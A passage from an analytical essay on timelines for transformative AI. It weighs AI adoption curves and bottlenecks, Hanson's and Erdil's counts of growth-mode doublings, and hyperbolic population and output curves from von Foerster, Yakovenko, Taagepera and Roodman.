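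Some of the drop between stages may come from how output is measured. AI can write more lines than a task needs, which would exaggerate the rise at the top of the table. A release counts as one whether it contains one new feature or fifty. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies write for their own use, where the gains might be larger. They also warn that results for software may not carry over to other industries.

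The remaining bottlenecks can also shrink, as each generation of tools has taken over more of the later stages. Tools that only complete a programmer's code raised releases by 10 percent. The total increase reached 30 percent once developers also had agents, which can prepare a whole set of changes for a person to review.

### Adoption as a separate S-curve

Companies also need time to adopt AI. Adoption has a known ceiling, unlike capability, because the share of companies that use AI can't exceed 100 percent. In figures from 2026, the share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months.

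If adoption follows a logistic curve, the ratio of users to non-users is doubling about every 22 months. At that rate, half of firms would use AI in 3.4 years and 90 percent in a little over nine. AI's time horizon doubles every 131 days, five times as fast. The adoption estimates rest on a single four-point rise, which is weak evidence for a whole curve. If the rise had been three points, the halfway mark would be more than a year later.

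The share of firms using AI is also a poor measure of how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts letters with AI or AI handles half the firm's orders. Use within firms could keep growing long after every firm had adopted AI, or it could stay limited for years.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who call AI a "normal technology", expect this process to be slow. They divide it into three stages. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, building a new language model is invention, turning it into a better legal research tool is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Most recent advances in AI belong to invention, and in their view diffusion has barely begun. Narayanan adds in *AI as Normal Technology* that tests of a model don't show whether products built on it are useful. On this account,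 a chart of time horizons measures progress in invention, the stage that matters least for when transformative AI will arrive.

History gives some support to the argument that growing capability can have a bounded economic effect. Jones's slides point out that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy, and that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after one won a desert race in 2005. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, but reading scans is only part of their job, and radiologists today are more numerous and better paid.

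### Whether AI can remove its own bottlenecks

Earlier technologies couldn't do the work needed for their own adoption. An electric motor can't redesign a factory, but a sufficiently capable AI system might. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) grants that human labour has always limited what adding more machines could achieve, but argues that AI could remove that limit by speeding up progress in robotics. Growth would start gradually because people would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, which could later build more robots themselves.

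Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti's model spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no category for AI systems that act as workers. If companies could add digital workers as easily as they add computers, the main constraint in the model, the slow growth of human labour, would weaken. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model with them.

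*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, predicts that robots will match typical human workers at general labour around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. In Jones's model, a low σ slows growth because people still do the scarce tasks, so σ would matter much less once machines could do them. Energy and other physical limits would then constrain growth instead. But the forecast assumes that the rapid progress on METR's software tasks will carry over to physical ones. Robots also have to be manufactured, and according to the post, ordinary hardware engineering is now the main obstacle.

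The hardest bottleneck to remove may be the need for people to check AI's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls verification the last weak link and argues that, even with 99 percent of execution automated, the remaining 1 percent of human oversight would prevent runaway growth. If so, output could still rise 100-fold by Amdahl's law, or about sevenfold if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3. The smaller rise would still be an enormous change if it happened within a decade or two.

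The economic models don't rule out such changes. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites a 2026 model by Davidson and others in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines take over the last essential tasks. Their disagreement with Bayesian Investor is mostly about when that happens, and a time horizon in software can't resolve that.

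### How far the date moves

Karnofsky's detailed definition allows AI to count as transformative once it *can* do most jobs, even if it isn't yet doing them. By that standard, slow adoption doesn't change the arrival date. Physical work still matters, because AI that can do only software tasks doesn't qualify.

If transformation means a change in the economy, it comes later. At 131 days per doubling, AI systems would reach month-long tasks in July 2027, but on the adoption curve half of US firms would not be using AI until late 2029. If the change requires that much adoption, the delay is almost two and a half years, or nearly seven doublings of the time horizon. Raising the task-length threshold about 100-fold would cause the same delay. Requiring 90 percent of firms to use AI would move the date to 2035. The real delay could be shorter, because firms that already use AI can switch to a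 better model in a day, or longer, because they may have to reorganise before a better model is of much use.

Growth of 30 percent a year could be delayed by decades. Even in Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation, growth passes that level sometime between 2040 and 2060. If some essential tasks always need people, growth might never reach 30 percent, or might stay there for only a few years. Bayesian Investor's forecast of 2040 or earlier depends on robots removing such limits soon after AI masters office work.

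Two effects of AI could come without this delay. AI companies use their own systems as soon as they build them, so research can speed up before the rest of the economy adopts them. Jones also warns that weak links may bring harm sooner, though they delay the benefits, because an attacker has to break only one link. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system long before AI had doubled incomes.

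## Counting doublings between historical eras

Weak links make it hard to calculate how capable AI would affect output. The economist Robin Hanson avoided that problem in the paper he worked on from 1998 to 2000. He counted how many times output had doubled in each of his growth modes: hunting, farming and industry.

### Two million years of world product

Nobody measured world product before the last century or two, so Hanson used estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong that go back to one million BC. DeLong started from population estimates, because income per head stayed close to subsistence for most of history, and estimated income from population growth using a simple linear relation. The early figures are rough, and DeLong (2026), in *Econ 210a :: Why the Agrarian Age Stayed Poor*, still calls such numbers "my guesses". Open Philanthropy credits Hanson as the first to look at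 output, rather than population, over so long a span.

Hanson replaced DeLong's oldest figures, which came from a single 1960 article, with two newer estimates of about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million in 750,000 BC. This gave him 54 data points. His unit of output is the amount that supports one person at subsistence level.

He then fitted a sum of exponentials,

W(t) = A₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …,

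where W is world product and each term has its own starting level A and doubling time T. The slowest term starts out largest, and faster ones overtake it in turn. Four terms fit the record with an average error of 1.8 percent. Hanson listed the growth of the largest animal brains beside them for comparison:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
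| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | unknown | about 16 |
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 150-fold | 8.7 |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 270-fold | 7.5 |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15-fold | 3.2 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4-fold | over 6.3 |

The best hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an average error of 10 percent, though it has only three parameters, compared with eight for the sum of exponentials.

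Hanson could not say what the unnamed mode was. It seems to be there only because the industrial revolution was too gradual for a plain sum of a farming term and an industry term. He therefore tried a second fit that lets eras blend. It combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

When *a* is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger *a* makes the switch between modes more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very slow. Three terms were now enough, with doubling times of 224,000 years for hunting, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. *a* was 2.4 at the start of farming and 0.094 at the start of industry. Hanson's explanation is that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, while industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for factories.

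The second fit has as many parameters as the first and a slightly smaller error, and Hanson preferred it. But its industrial mode does not overtake the farming mode until 2020, which would place much of the twentieth-century economy, including most office and factory work, in the farming mode.

### Ten dates for the next transition

To forecast how long the industrial mode might last, Hanson assumed that the number of doublings in each mode comes from the same probability distribution, and used the counts from past modes as samples. For the second fit, he also tried counting the doublings of a mode's own term while that term dominates, instead of the doublings of world product.

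| If industry lasts as many doublings as | First fit | Second fit | Second fit, other rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unnamed mode | 1963 | – | – |
| Farming | 2032 | 1976 | 2067 |
| Hunting | 2066 | 1996 | 2075 |
| Brain growth | 2162 | 2072 | 2120 |

Hanson listed the dates for farming and hunting without saying which was which, but more doublings take longer, so the later date must belong to the era with more doublings.

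Counting from 2020 at 6.3 years per doubling gives 2068 for farming's 7.6 doublings and 2076 for hunting's 8.9, which matches the last column. The first column is harder to reproduce. If industry had completed 6.3 doublings by 2000 and each takes 15 years, it would match farming in 2018 and hunting in 2036, but the column lists 2032 and 2066. Hanson measures a mode's growth against what the earlier modes alone would have produced, which may explain part of the difference, but he doesn't show his calculation.

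Three of the ten dates had already passed when he wrote. This doesn't refute the method, because each date is only one guess at an era's length, which varies. But the dates depend heavily on the choice of fit and rule, so the same farming era in the same data can give 1976, 2032 or 2067.

Hanson estimated the speed of the next mode in the same way, by applying past speed-ups to the present doubling time. The first fit gives a new doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The second gives 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, because its two historical speed-ups and the one from brains to hunting are all close to 200-fold.

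### How the fits do on later data

Hanson also fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with the twentieth century. World product grew 37-fold by 2000, while the first model predicted 35-fold growth and the second predicted 22-fold. The second model got the new doubling time almost exactly right, at 6.4 years instead of 6.3, but put the changeover to industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Hanson concluded that "timing estimates, therefore, seem less reliable than growth rate estimates".

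That is fair as a verdict on the fits, but the industrial revolution was well under way by 1900, so the test shows that the models could extend a transition already visible in the data, not that counting doublings could have predicted one. A farmer who knew that hunting had lasted 8.7 doublings and expected farming to last as long would have predicted the next transition in about AD 2780, a thousand years too late. Using the count for brain growth, the farmer would have predicted it after AD 9000. The thousand-year error is only 1.2 farming doublings, and 1.2 doublings take 18 years in the industrial mode. The rule might therefore be useful now even though it would have failed badly in the past.

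The fits can also be tested against growth since 2000, and the one Hanson preferred does badly. His formula gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, so the economy should then grow at the average of their two rates, doubling every 12.5 years. Growth should have been speeding up towards that pace, but Roodman reports that world product took from 2000 to 2019 to double, longer than the 15 years of the late twentieth century. The first fit, with a constant doubling time of 15 years, is closer but also too fast.

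### From "within 50 years" to "overdue"

Hanson (1998) first announced the result in June 1998 in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, with a faster mode possible "within the next 50 years or so" and a doubling time between one month and four years. That month he also published a different argument, about the supply of and demand for investment. Its summary, reprinted in *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts*, put explosive growth roughly a century and a half away. By May 2000 the growth-mode paper forecast that a dramatic change would "likely" come within a century, but the final version, from December, is more cautious.

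Hanson made a bolder forecast in a 2004 essay for a general audience. Finney (2004), in *Robin Hanson*, reposted the essay to a mailing list. Hanson wrote that the regularity of past transitions allows "a remarkably precise prediction": a new mode would begin within about seven more doublings, or seventy years, and wealth would then double every 7 to 16 days. He presumably got seven by subtracting the nine or so doublings that industry had completed from the 16 of brain growth. Seventy years assumes ten years per doubling, but Hanson gives 15 years in the same essay, which would make seven doublings take 105 years.

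Finney admired the essay but questioned how its forecast, that some computer technology would quickly push the world economy into very fast growth, fitted with what Hanson had argued elsewhere. Hanson had said that a single invention was unlikely to have this effect, because the economy takes a long time to absorb even a technology as widely useful as the computer.

In 2008 Hanson updated the count in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. Output had doubled nine times under hunting, seven times under farming and ten times so far under industry. If the numbers are similar "for some as yet unknown reason", he wrote, then "we seem already overdue for another transition". Based on the count for brain growth instead, the transition was due around 2075. He warned that only fools would confidently expect all the patterns to continue, but thought it was also foolish to ignore them. In *Flexible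 Law Wins* he again said a transition was overdue, and both there and in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he expected it within roughly a century.

These forecasts are hard to check. The 1998 window closes in about 2048, and the later ones extend into the next century. One reader of *Testing My Growth Model*, another of Hanson's posts, complained that if growth took off in 2130, Hanson would be right but nearly everyone who had heard the prediction would be dead.

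### Random waiting times

The forecaster Ege Erdil turned Hanson's sample dates into probabilities. He assumed that every doubling carries the same unknown chance of ending an era. As evidence he used Hanson's counts of 8.9 doublings for hunting and 7.5 for farming, plus ten doublings of industry without a transition. He started from a standard prior that favours no particular length, and ran a simulation. The same assumptions lead to a formula:

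P(more than x further doublings) = (26.4 / (26.4 + x))².

The 26.4 is the total number of doublings observed in the three eras, and the exponent is 2 because two of them have ended. Gott's formula for the life of a trend has the same form, with years instead of doublings and an exponent of 1. With a doubling time of 20 years, the results are:

| Further doublings | Years | Chance of a transition by then |
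|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 14% |
| 5 | 100 | 29% |
| 11 | 220 | 50% |
| 57 | 1,140 | 90% |

Hanson and Erdil use nearly the same counts but draw opposite conclusions from the length of the industrial era. Hanson assumes that eras have a typical length, which the industrial era has exceeded, and concludes that a transition is overdue. Erdil assumes that each doubling has the same chance of bringing a transition, so no era is ever overdue to end, and a long one suggests that the chance is small. At the start of the industrial era, Erdil's model would have given a median of 6.8 doublings before the next transition. After ten doublings without one, it gives a median of 11 more.

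The counts offer slight support for Hanson's reading. If waiting times were as random as Erdil assumes, two counts as close as 8.9 and 7.5 doublings would occur only about 9 percent of the time. But two numbers can easily be close by chance, and the industrial era has already lasted more doublings than either earlier era.

Erdil also tried a distribution that makes very long eras more likely. The same kind of calculation then gives a median of about 175 further doublings, or 3,500 years, instead of 11 doublings. He preferred the first version because growth on that scale probably exceeds physical limits. The choice is reasonable, but it makes the forecast depend more on the shape of the assumed distribution than on the historical record.

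Erdil used the result as a starting point to adjust using evidence about AI. He compared it with a summary of Cotra's Bio Anchors report that gave transformative AI a 50 percent chance by 2055, less than two doublings away. Moving from 14 percent to 50 percent requires evidence about six times as likely if a transition is coming within two doublings as if it isn't. Erdil thought AI progress fell far short of this. Whether METR's time horizons or the speed-up at Anthropic now meet it depends on what those measurements imply for the economy, which can't be determined from past eras.

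He gave AI a 65 percent chance of being the cause if a transition happens within a hundred years. Multiplied by the 29 percent in the table, this gives about a 19 percent chance of a transition caused by AI in that time. Erdil has since put more weight on a different count. In the podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu ask how many core abilities AI systems still need to have a very broad economic effect, and how many they have gained over the past 10 or 15 years.

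### Two transitions, chosen afterwards

Holtz wrote in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies* that Erdil was "pointing to just two particular transitions in all of human history". He argued that calling them phase shifts suggests that one underlying process produced both, when they could be separate events with little in common. Erdil granted that the evidence is scant, but replied that a forecaster needs some model, and that assuming the present growth rate will last has no better support, since growth rates have changed enormously over thousands of years.

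Erdil's reply justifies keeping an open mind about another transition, but not predicting when it will happen. Karnofsky takes roughly this position in *A note on historical economic growth*. He finds no very strong reason to think that the timing of growth modes follows any pattern, but still considers Hanson's extrapolation a reasonable best guess. He uses it mainly to answer people who demand extraordinary evidence for any forecast that breaks with steady growth.

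Hanson and Erdil also had to decide where each era begins, and that decision largely determines whether the industrial era is overdue to end. In the first fit, industry begins in 1903 and completes 6.3 doublings by 2000, fewer than hunting or farming. Merging it with the unnamed mode before it moves the start back to 1730 and raises the count to 9.5, more than either. Hanson's 2008 count of ten doublings uses the merged era.

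Doubling times also changed gradually around the industrial revolution. *Hyperbolic growth*, which uses figures from DeLong, lists successive doubling times of 600 years (ending in 1570), 200 years, 100 years and 40 years. This pattern could be a slow switch between two fixed growth rates or one smooth acceleration.

The older eras are even more doubtful. The count for brain growth starts when animals first appear in large numbers in the fossil record, and it tracks only the largest brains because the size of the typical animal hardly changed. Hanson noted that this measure isn't directly comparable with world product. Yet it produces the latest date in every column of his table, and the only one of his 2008 dates that had not already passed.

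Hanson has also changed his list of eras before humans. In 2008 he suggested the expansion of the universe as a possible first era, but in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* he began with the growth of genomes. By his account, the universe has completed barely one doubling. Genomes doubled every half billion years from about ten billion years ago until the era of brains began half a billion years ago, which makes 19 doublings. With counts of 1, 19, 16, 9 and 7, the eras no longer have similar numbers of doublings. A forecaster can restore the similarity by keeping only hunting and farming, but that leaves just two cases.

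In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson looked for support in archaeology. If hunting was a single growth mode, there should have been no separate revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, though many archaeologists once believed there was one. He cited evidence that people made stone-tipped spears 200,000 years earlier than researchers had thought, and that a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan already had features typical of much later farming villages. One commenter wished he had declared the test before seeing the data. The finds fit smooth acceleration at least as well, because they suggest that farming arrived gradually.

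### Why an economy would count its doublings

A count of doublings can give a date only if something makes an era end after a certain amount of growth. The first fit, a sum of exponentials, has no such mechanism. Roodman points out that it implies the growth behind every later revolution was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at a level too low to notice. Hanson's industrial term, traced backwards, falls to the output of one person at subsistence in about 1430, and is even smaller before then.

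Hanson says a new growth mode may need an economy of a certain scale. Farming may not have been feasible until there were enough hunters in one place, nor industry until there were enough farmers. A mode would then begin when world product, population density or technology reached some minimum level.

This explains why growth brings transitions closer and why a faster mode didn't start earlier, but not why the required levels should be evenly spaced. Farming began when output was about 400 times its level in 2 million BC, and the modern acceleration began after a further 180-fold rise. The next mode might need an economy 200 times as large as it was then, or a million times as large. Knowing the first two levels exactly wouldn't be enough to infer the third without some reason for the spacing.

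Hanson also offered a probabilistic version, in which a bigger economy makes more attempts to discover a new mode. His own figures allow a rough check. If attempts are proportional to output, the number made in an era is proportional to the era's final output multiplied by its doubling time. Farming ended with about 180 times the output of hunting but doubled about 270 times as fast, so the two eras had similar numbers of attempts, as the theory requires. Industry doubles only 57 times as fast as farming did, but output grew about 700-fold between 1730 and 2000. Industry therefore passed farming's total number of attempts in the 1940s and had made about a dozen times as many by 2000.

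By that count, the lack of a new growth mode is surprising, unless each mode is harder to discover than the last or output is the wrong measure of attempts. Hanson later observed that roughly similar numbers of people have lived in each era, which would fit measuring eras by the number of people who lived in them. This would give different timing from counting doublings of output, because income per person has risen so much in the industrial era.

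### Where AI comes in

None of the 54 data points concerns AI. They could at most show that a new growth mode is likely, and Hanson needed a separate argument for what would cause it. In 2004 he noted that labour receives about 70 percent of world income, while land and energy receive little, so an invention that replaced workers would matter far more than cheap energy or space travel. He thought ordinary AI software might take centuries to do this at the rate it was improving. He expected the change to come instead from emulations, which are computer simulations of scanned human brains.

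*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* explains how replacing workers could produce such fast growth. Factories can already double their physical capital in a few weeks to a few months. But more capital is of little use without more workers, and the human population grows slowly. If machines could do nearly all the work, output would be roughly proportional to capital, and the economy could grow as fast as factories can make more factories and machines. Hanson puts the doubling time at a month or so. This argument is stronger than the count of doublings and doesn't depend on it. It gives reason to expect very fast growth once machines can replace nearly all workers, but predicting when that will happen requires evidence about what machines can do.

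Under Hanson's model, if a new mode starts as a small sector growing at its own fast rate, that sector should be visible before it takes over. Hanson found a possible example in science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. World product took around a century to double at that time, but its doubling time later fell to 15 years as well. AI is the obvious candidate today, but its growth doesn't clearly match his forecast. The capital spending of the four largest technology companies doubles every 1.2 years and METR's time horizon every 131 days, both far slower than the one to two weeks that his preferred fit predicts. The spending rate is close to the one-year estimate from his first fit. Hanson also warns that fast-growing sectors almost always slow down as the size of the economy begins to limit them.

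Erdil is less hopeful about spotting the sector early, since nobody in 1400 could have picked out industry as unusually fast-growing. He estimates that past transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance, which today would be under ten years. In a 2004 essay, Hanson imagines a scenario with even less notice, in which world growth rises from 6 percent in 2040 to a noticeable 8 percent in 2042, 50 percent in 2044 and 500 percent in 2046. If transitions happen that way, the steady growth of the past few decades is weak evidence that no transition is near.

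## Growth curves that reach infinity on a date

In Hanson's model, growth speeds up when a new mode replaces an old one, whereas growth on a hyperbolic curve speeds up continuously. The curve reaches infinity on a date that forecasters can calculate, and they have fitted such curves to world population and world economic output. The best-known date, 13 November 2026, has passed.

### Infinity on a Friday

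In November 1960, the journal *Science* published a forecast by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is population and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, population doubles each time the years left before 2026.87 fall by half. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent.

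The fitted date falls in mid-November 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen as saying that von Foerster chose the 13th as a joke because it was his own birthday. Cohen adds that von Foerster's article gave a margin of five and a half years either way.

The table compares the formula with later population figures, in billions. The figures up to 2010 are averages of published estimates, taken from *A world population growth model* (Taagepera, 2014), and the last is from *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025).

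| Year | Formula | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 6.9 |
| 2023 | 47 | 8.1 |

For 30 years, the formula erred mainly by slightly underestimating population. UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to lag behind its predictions around 1993.

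Growth had begun to slow long before that. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts its peak at 2.1 percent a year, in 1968. The formula required 1.7 percent that year, so the real population was still pulling ahead of the formula's figure. By 1990 the formula required 2.7 percent, but growth over the next decade averaged 1.3 percent. Anyone who compared only population totals would have noticed nothing wrong for 25 years. *Science* published a piece by Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987, according to the list in his *Papers on World Population*.

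According to IBTimes UK's *'Another Doomsday?'* (2026), critics had objected from the start that the formula ignored practical limits on how fast human populations can grow. Eighteen months before its final date, for instance, the formula has the population doubling in nine months, the length of a pregnancy. This shows that the formula must fail before that date, but not that it would fail as early as the 1990s.

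Von Foerster and his colleagues also claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, using the evidence available in their own times. But these errors are measured from the date given in the 1960 article itself, so they indicate only that early and late data gave similar answers and don't test whether the answer was right.

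Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, argues that von Foerster never expected the explosion to happen. Von Foerster's article forecast an infinite population only if growth continued as it had for two thousand years, and it ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat" to hold population steady by roughly halving the birth rate. IBTimes UK notes that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

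### More people, more ideas

In most species, a larger population means more competition for food, which slows growth. Von Foerster and his colleagues suggested that a larger human population grows faster because people can communicate and so join forces against nature.

Later researchers put technology at the centre of the explanation. Roodman credits the economist Michael Kremer, who in 1993 built on work by the demographer Ronald Lee and used population estimates going back a million years. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Roodman writes that for most of history, new knowledge about wheat or sheep increased the population but hardly changed how well people lived.

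Taagepera gives a mathematical version of this loop. If P is population and T is technology,

dP/dt = kTⁿP and dT/dt = hPᵐT,

where k, h, n and m are positive constants. If technology stood still, population would grow exponentially, and if population stood still, technology would. When each speeds up the other, Tⁿ stays proportional to Pᵐ. Substituting this into the first equation gives

dP/dt = (hn/m) × P^(1+m),

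which is the hyperbolic equation, with m in place of b. Two exponential processes have combined into one that reaches infinity.

The constant m measures how strongly population size affects the growth rate of technology. At m = 1, doubling the population makes technology grow twice as fast, as if each person had ideas independently. The 1960 formula implies a value very close to 1. Taagepera's own fit to population between the years 400 and 1900 gives 1.43, so doubling the population makes technology grow 2.7 times as fast. He suggests that a value above 1 means innovators help one another.

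The loop broke because better technology began making people richer instead of more numerous. Origo's *Két hét múlva világvége?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, explains that medicine, hygiene and better food supplies had made population grow by keeping more children alive, not by increasing births per family. As fewer children died, parents had fewer children, especially once they moved to cities and had contraception.

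Davidson dates the break to about 1880, but world population growth did not peak until the 1960s. Both dates can be right, because falling death rates could keep world population growth rising for decades after birth rates began to fall in richer countries. A growth curve can therefore keep accelerating for about 80 years after its cause starts to fail.

### A peak or a plateau instead

Yakovenko, a physicist, refitted the population record using data up to 2023. He plotted 1/N, where N is the population, because hyperbolic growth then appears as a straight line that reaches zero on the date when N would become infinite. The points from about 1800 to 2000 lie close to a line that reaches zero in 2030, a few years after von Foerster's date. After 2000, the points curve away above the line.

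To follow the bend, Yakovenko borrowed a method that physicists use to stop two curves from crossing. In simplified form, his formula is

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²),

where C is 263 billion and τ is 32 years. Long before 2030, τ hardly matters and growth is hyperbolic. Close to 2030, τ keeps the bottom of the fraction above zero, so population peaks at 8.23 billion instead of becoming infinite. It then falls to 5.8 billion by 2062.

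The fall comes from the formula rather than the data. The curve is symmetrical around 2030, so population must fall the same way it rose, and the population in 2062 must match that in 1998. There are no data from after the peak to test this. Yakovenko also argues that acceleration has to end because growth now happens on the scale of a human lifetime and can't get any faster. But a limit on the speed of growth would lead to steady growth at top speed, not to a decline.

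Yakovenko's peak is probably too low as well. World population was 8.06 billion in 2023, only 170 million below his maximum. It had grown by about 90 million a year since 2010. Even at 60 million a year, it would have passed his maximum by the spring of 2026. United Nations demographers expect a peak of 10.3 billion in 2084, according to Origo. Yakovenko replies that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. That is true, but allowing for such a delay gives up most of the precision that made his forecast interesting.

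Taagepera fitted much the same record with a curve that levels off at 10.2 billion and never declines. It stays within 9 percent of the population estimates from 400 to 2010 CE, except between 1200 and 1400. He found it hard to get a ceiling below 10.0 or above 10.4 billion, yet Yakovenko's equally smooth curve peaks at 8.2 billion. The narrow range reflects uncertainty about the constants in Taagepera's formula, but not about whether the formula is right. He warns that projecting an upper limit from early growth data can lead to major errors.

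### Roodman's alternative histories

World product is more likely than population to still be accelerating, because output kept growing quickly after birth rates fell. Roodman also considers it a better measure of a society's capacity to innovate. His series starts in 10,000 BCE with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a total of $1.6 billion in 1990 dollars. It ends in 2019 at $73.6 trillion, after 15.5 doublings.

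A simple hyperbolic curve that reaches infinity in 2047 fits this record very well. On a chart scaled to make the curve a straight line, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear as small deviations from the line. But a smooth curve can't represent the effects of plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added random shocks to the growth equation. A shock changes the size of the economy, which changes its later growth rate, so an early shock can have effects for thousands of years.

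He then used the fitted equation to simulate histories starting in 10,000 BCE. In one of a first batch of 20, output explodes by 3000 BCE, as if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years early. In others it still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE. Over the long run, though, nearly every history ends the same way:

| Starting point | Median year of explosion | Chance of never exploding |
|---|---|---|
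| 10,000 BCE | 1527 | 1 in 100 million |
| 2019 | 2047 | 1 in 10^69 |

Roodman had hoped that randomness would make infinity possible but not inevitable, but his model still made it almost certain. His 95 percent range for the 2047 date is 16 years either way. That range measures how precisely the data fix the median year, so it doesn't mean output has a 95 percent chance of exploding between 2031 and 2063. The tiny chances of never exploding also assume that the equation is correct. Roodman says in a note that his simulations leave out uncertainty about the model's structure, which matters most here.

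He tested the equation by fitting it only to data before a given year and then simulating forward to that year. Real output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though he had refitted the equation each time to include the earlier growth. If the equation were right, the chance of three given results in a row all being that high would be one in a thousand. So growth in the nineteenth century was faster than the equation predicts. It has been slower only in recent decades, with four low results in a row since 1990.

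World product is now growing much more slowly than Roodman's smooth curve requires. The curve passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Working back from these two values gives growth of about 7 percent in 2019 and 9 percent in 2026. World product actually grew 3.7 percent a year between 2000 and 2019, doubling over that period.

The infinite date also depends heavily on what the forecaster fits:

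| Fitted by | Quantity | Period | Infinite in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yakovenko, early curve | Population | 10,000 BCE to 1700 | 3130 |
| Taagepera | Population | 400 to 1900 | 1980 |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population | 1 to 1958 | 2026 |
| Yakovenko, later curve | Population | 1700 to 2000 | 2030 |
| Hanson | World product | From 2 million BC | 2004 |
| Roodman | World product | 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 |

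Even when the quantity and period are fixed, curves that reach infinity on different dates can fit the data. Yakovenko describes a 2001 study by Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette that tried curves reaching infinity in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000. By adjusting the exponent between 0.88 and 1.14, they could fit all three reasonably well.

### Making sense of an impossible prediction

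Roodman takes the curve seriously despite its impossible ending, partly because it follows from ordinary economics. Economists often treat output as the product of labour, capital, skills and technology. In the standard model, which Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, people invest part of their output in capital and skills, but labour and technology grow at fixed rates that don't depend on output, so long-run growth stays steady. Roodman asked what happens if output can increase every input, including labour and technology.

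In his example, an economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. After a generation of investment, it has two units of each input. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output is now 4. The next generation can add four units of each input instead of one, which brings each input to 6 and output to 36. In the generation after that, each input reaches 42 and output reaches 1,764. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have grown only exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8.

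An infinite result could mean that a model omits something that matters only at extremes, as Newton's physics omits effects that appear near the speed of light. Roodman suggests two such omissions, one of which is the time inventions take to spread. With that delay, an economy whose output feeds back into its growth would become extremely large but never infinite.

The other is natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that sunlight slowly increases and production uses up, output still exploded, but a thousand years sooner, because the stock grew at first. Then the resources ran out and output crashed. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, and notes that people in the simulation can't change their behaviour as resources run short. Still, the simulation shows that a model can reproduce the acceleration in the record without predicting endless growth.

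Roodman concludes that another economic explosion will come, most plausibly through AI, but this holds only if the long-run pattern continues. The low results since 1990 are evidence that it has stopped, at least for now. Roodman answers that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, but he can't tell whether this one will.

### If AI can do the work of people

Davidson argues that AI could cause explosive growth by restoring the loop, because an economy can turn extra wealth into AI workers, including researchers, even if parents don't want more children. Scott Alexander made the same argument in an essay, later an episode of the SSC Podcast (2019). He called the argument very speculative and credited most of the good ideas to AI researcher Paul Christiano.

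The argument needs four premises:

- Growth accelerated in the past because more people produced more ideas.
- It stopped accelerating because extra output no longer produced extra people.
- AI can replace people in research and in most other work.
- Nothing else stops growth before it becomes explosive.

The historical curve gives some support to the claim about people and ideas. Output and population did grow faster as they got larger, as the loop implies. But Hanson fits the same history with separate exponential modes, and the researcher Ben Garfinkel doubts that the early data are good enough to show steady acceleration. The curve also can't show what caused the acceleration. Yakovenko derives hyperbolic growth from a loop between population and the achievements of civilisation, such as knowledge and technology. For the period after 1700, he replaces those achievements with fossil fuels,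 and the equations work just as well. If fossil fuels caused the acceleration, adding researchers would not be enough to restart it.

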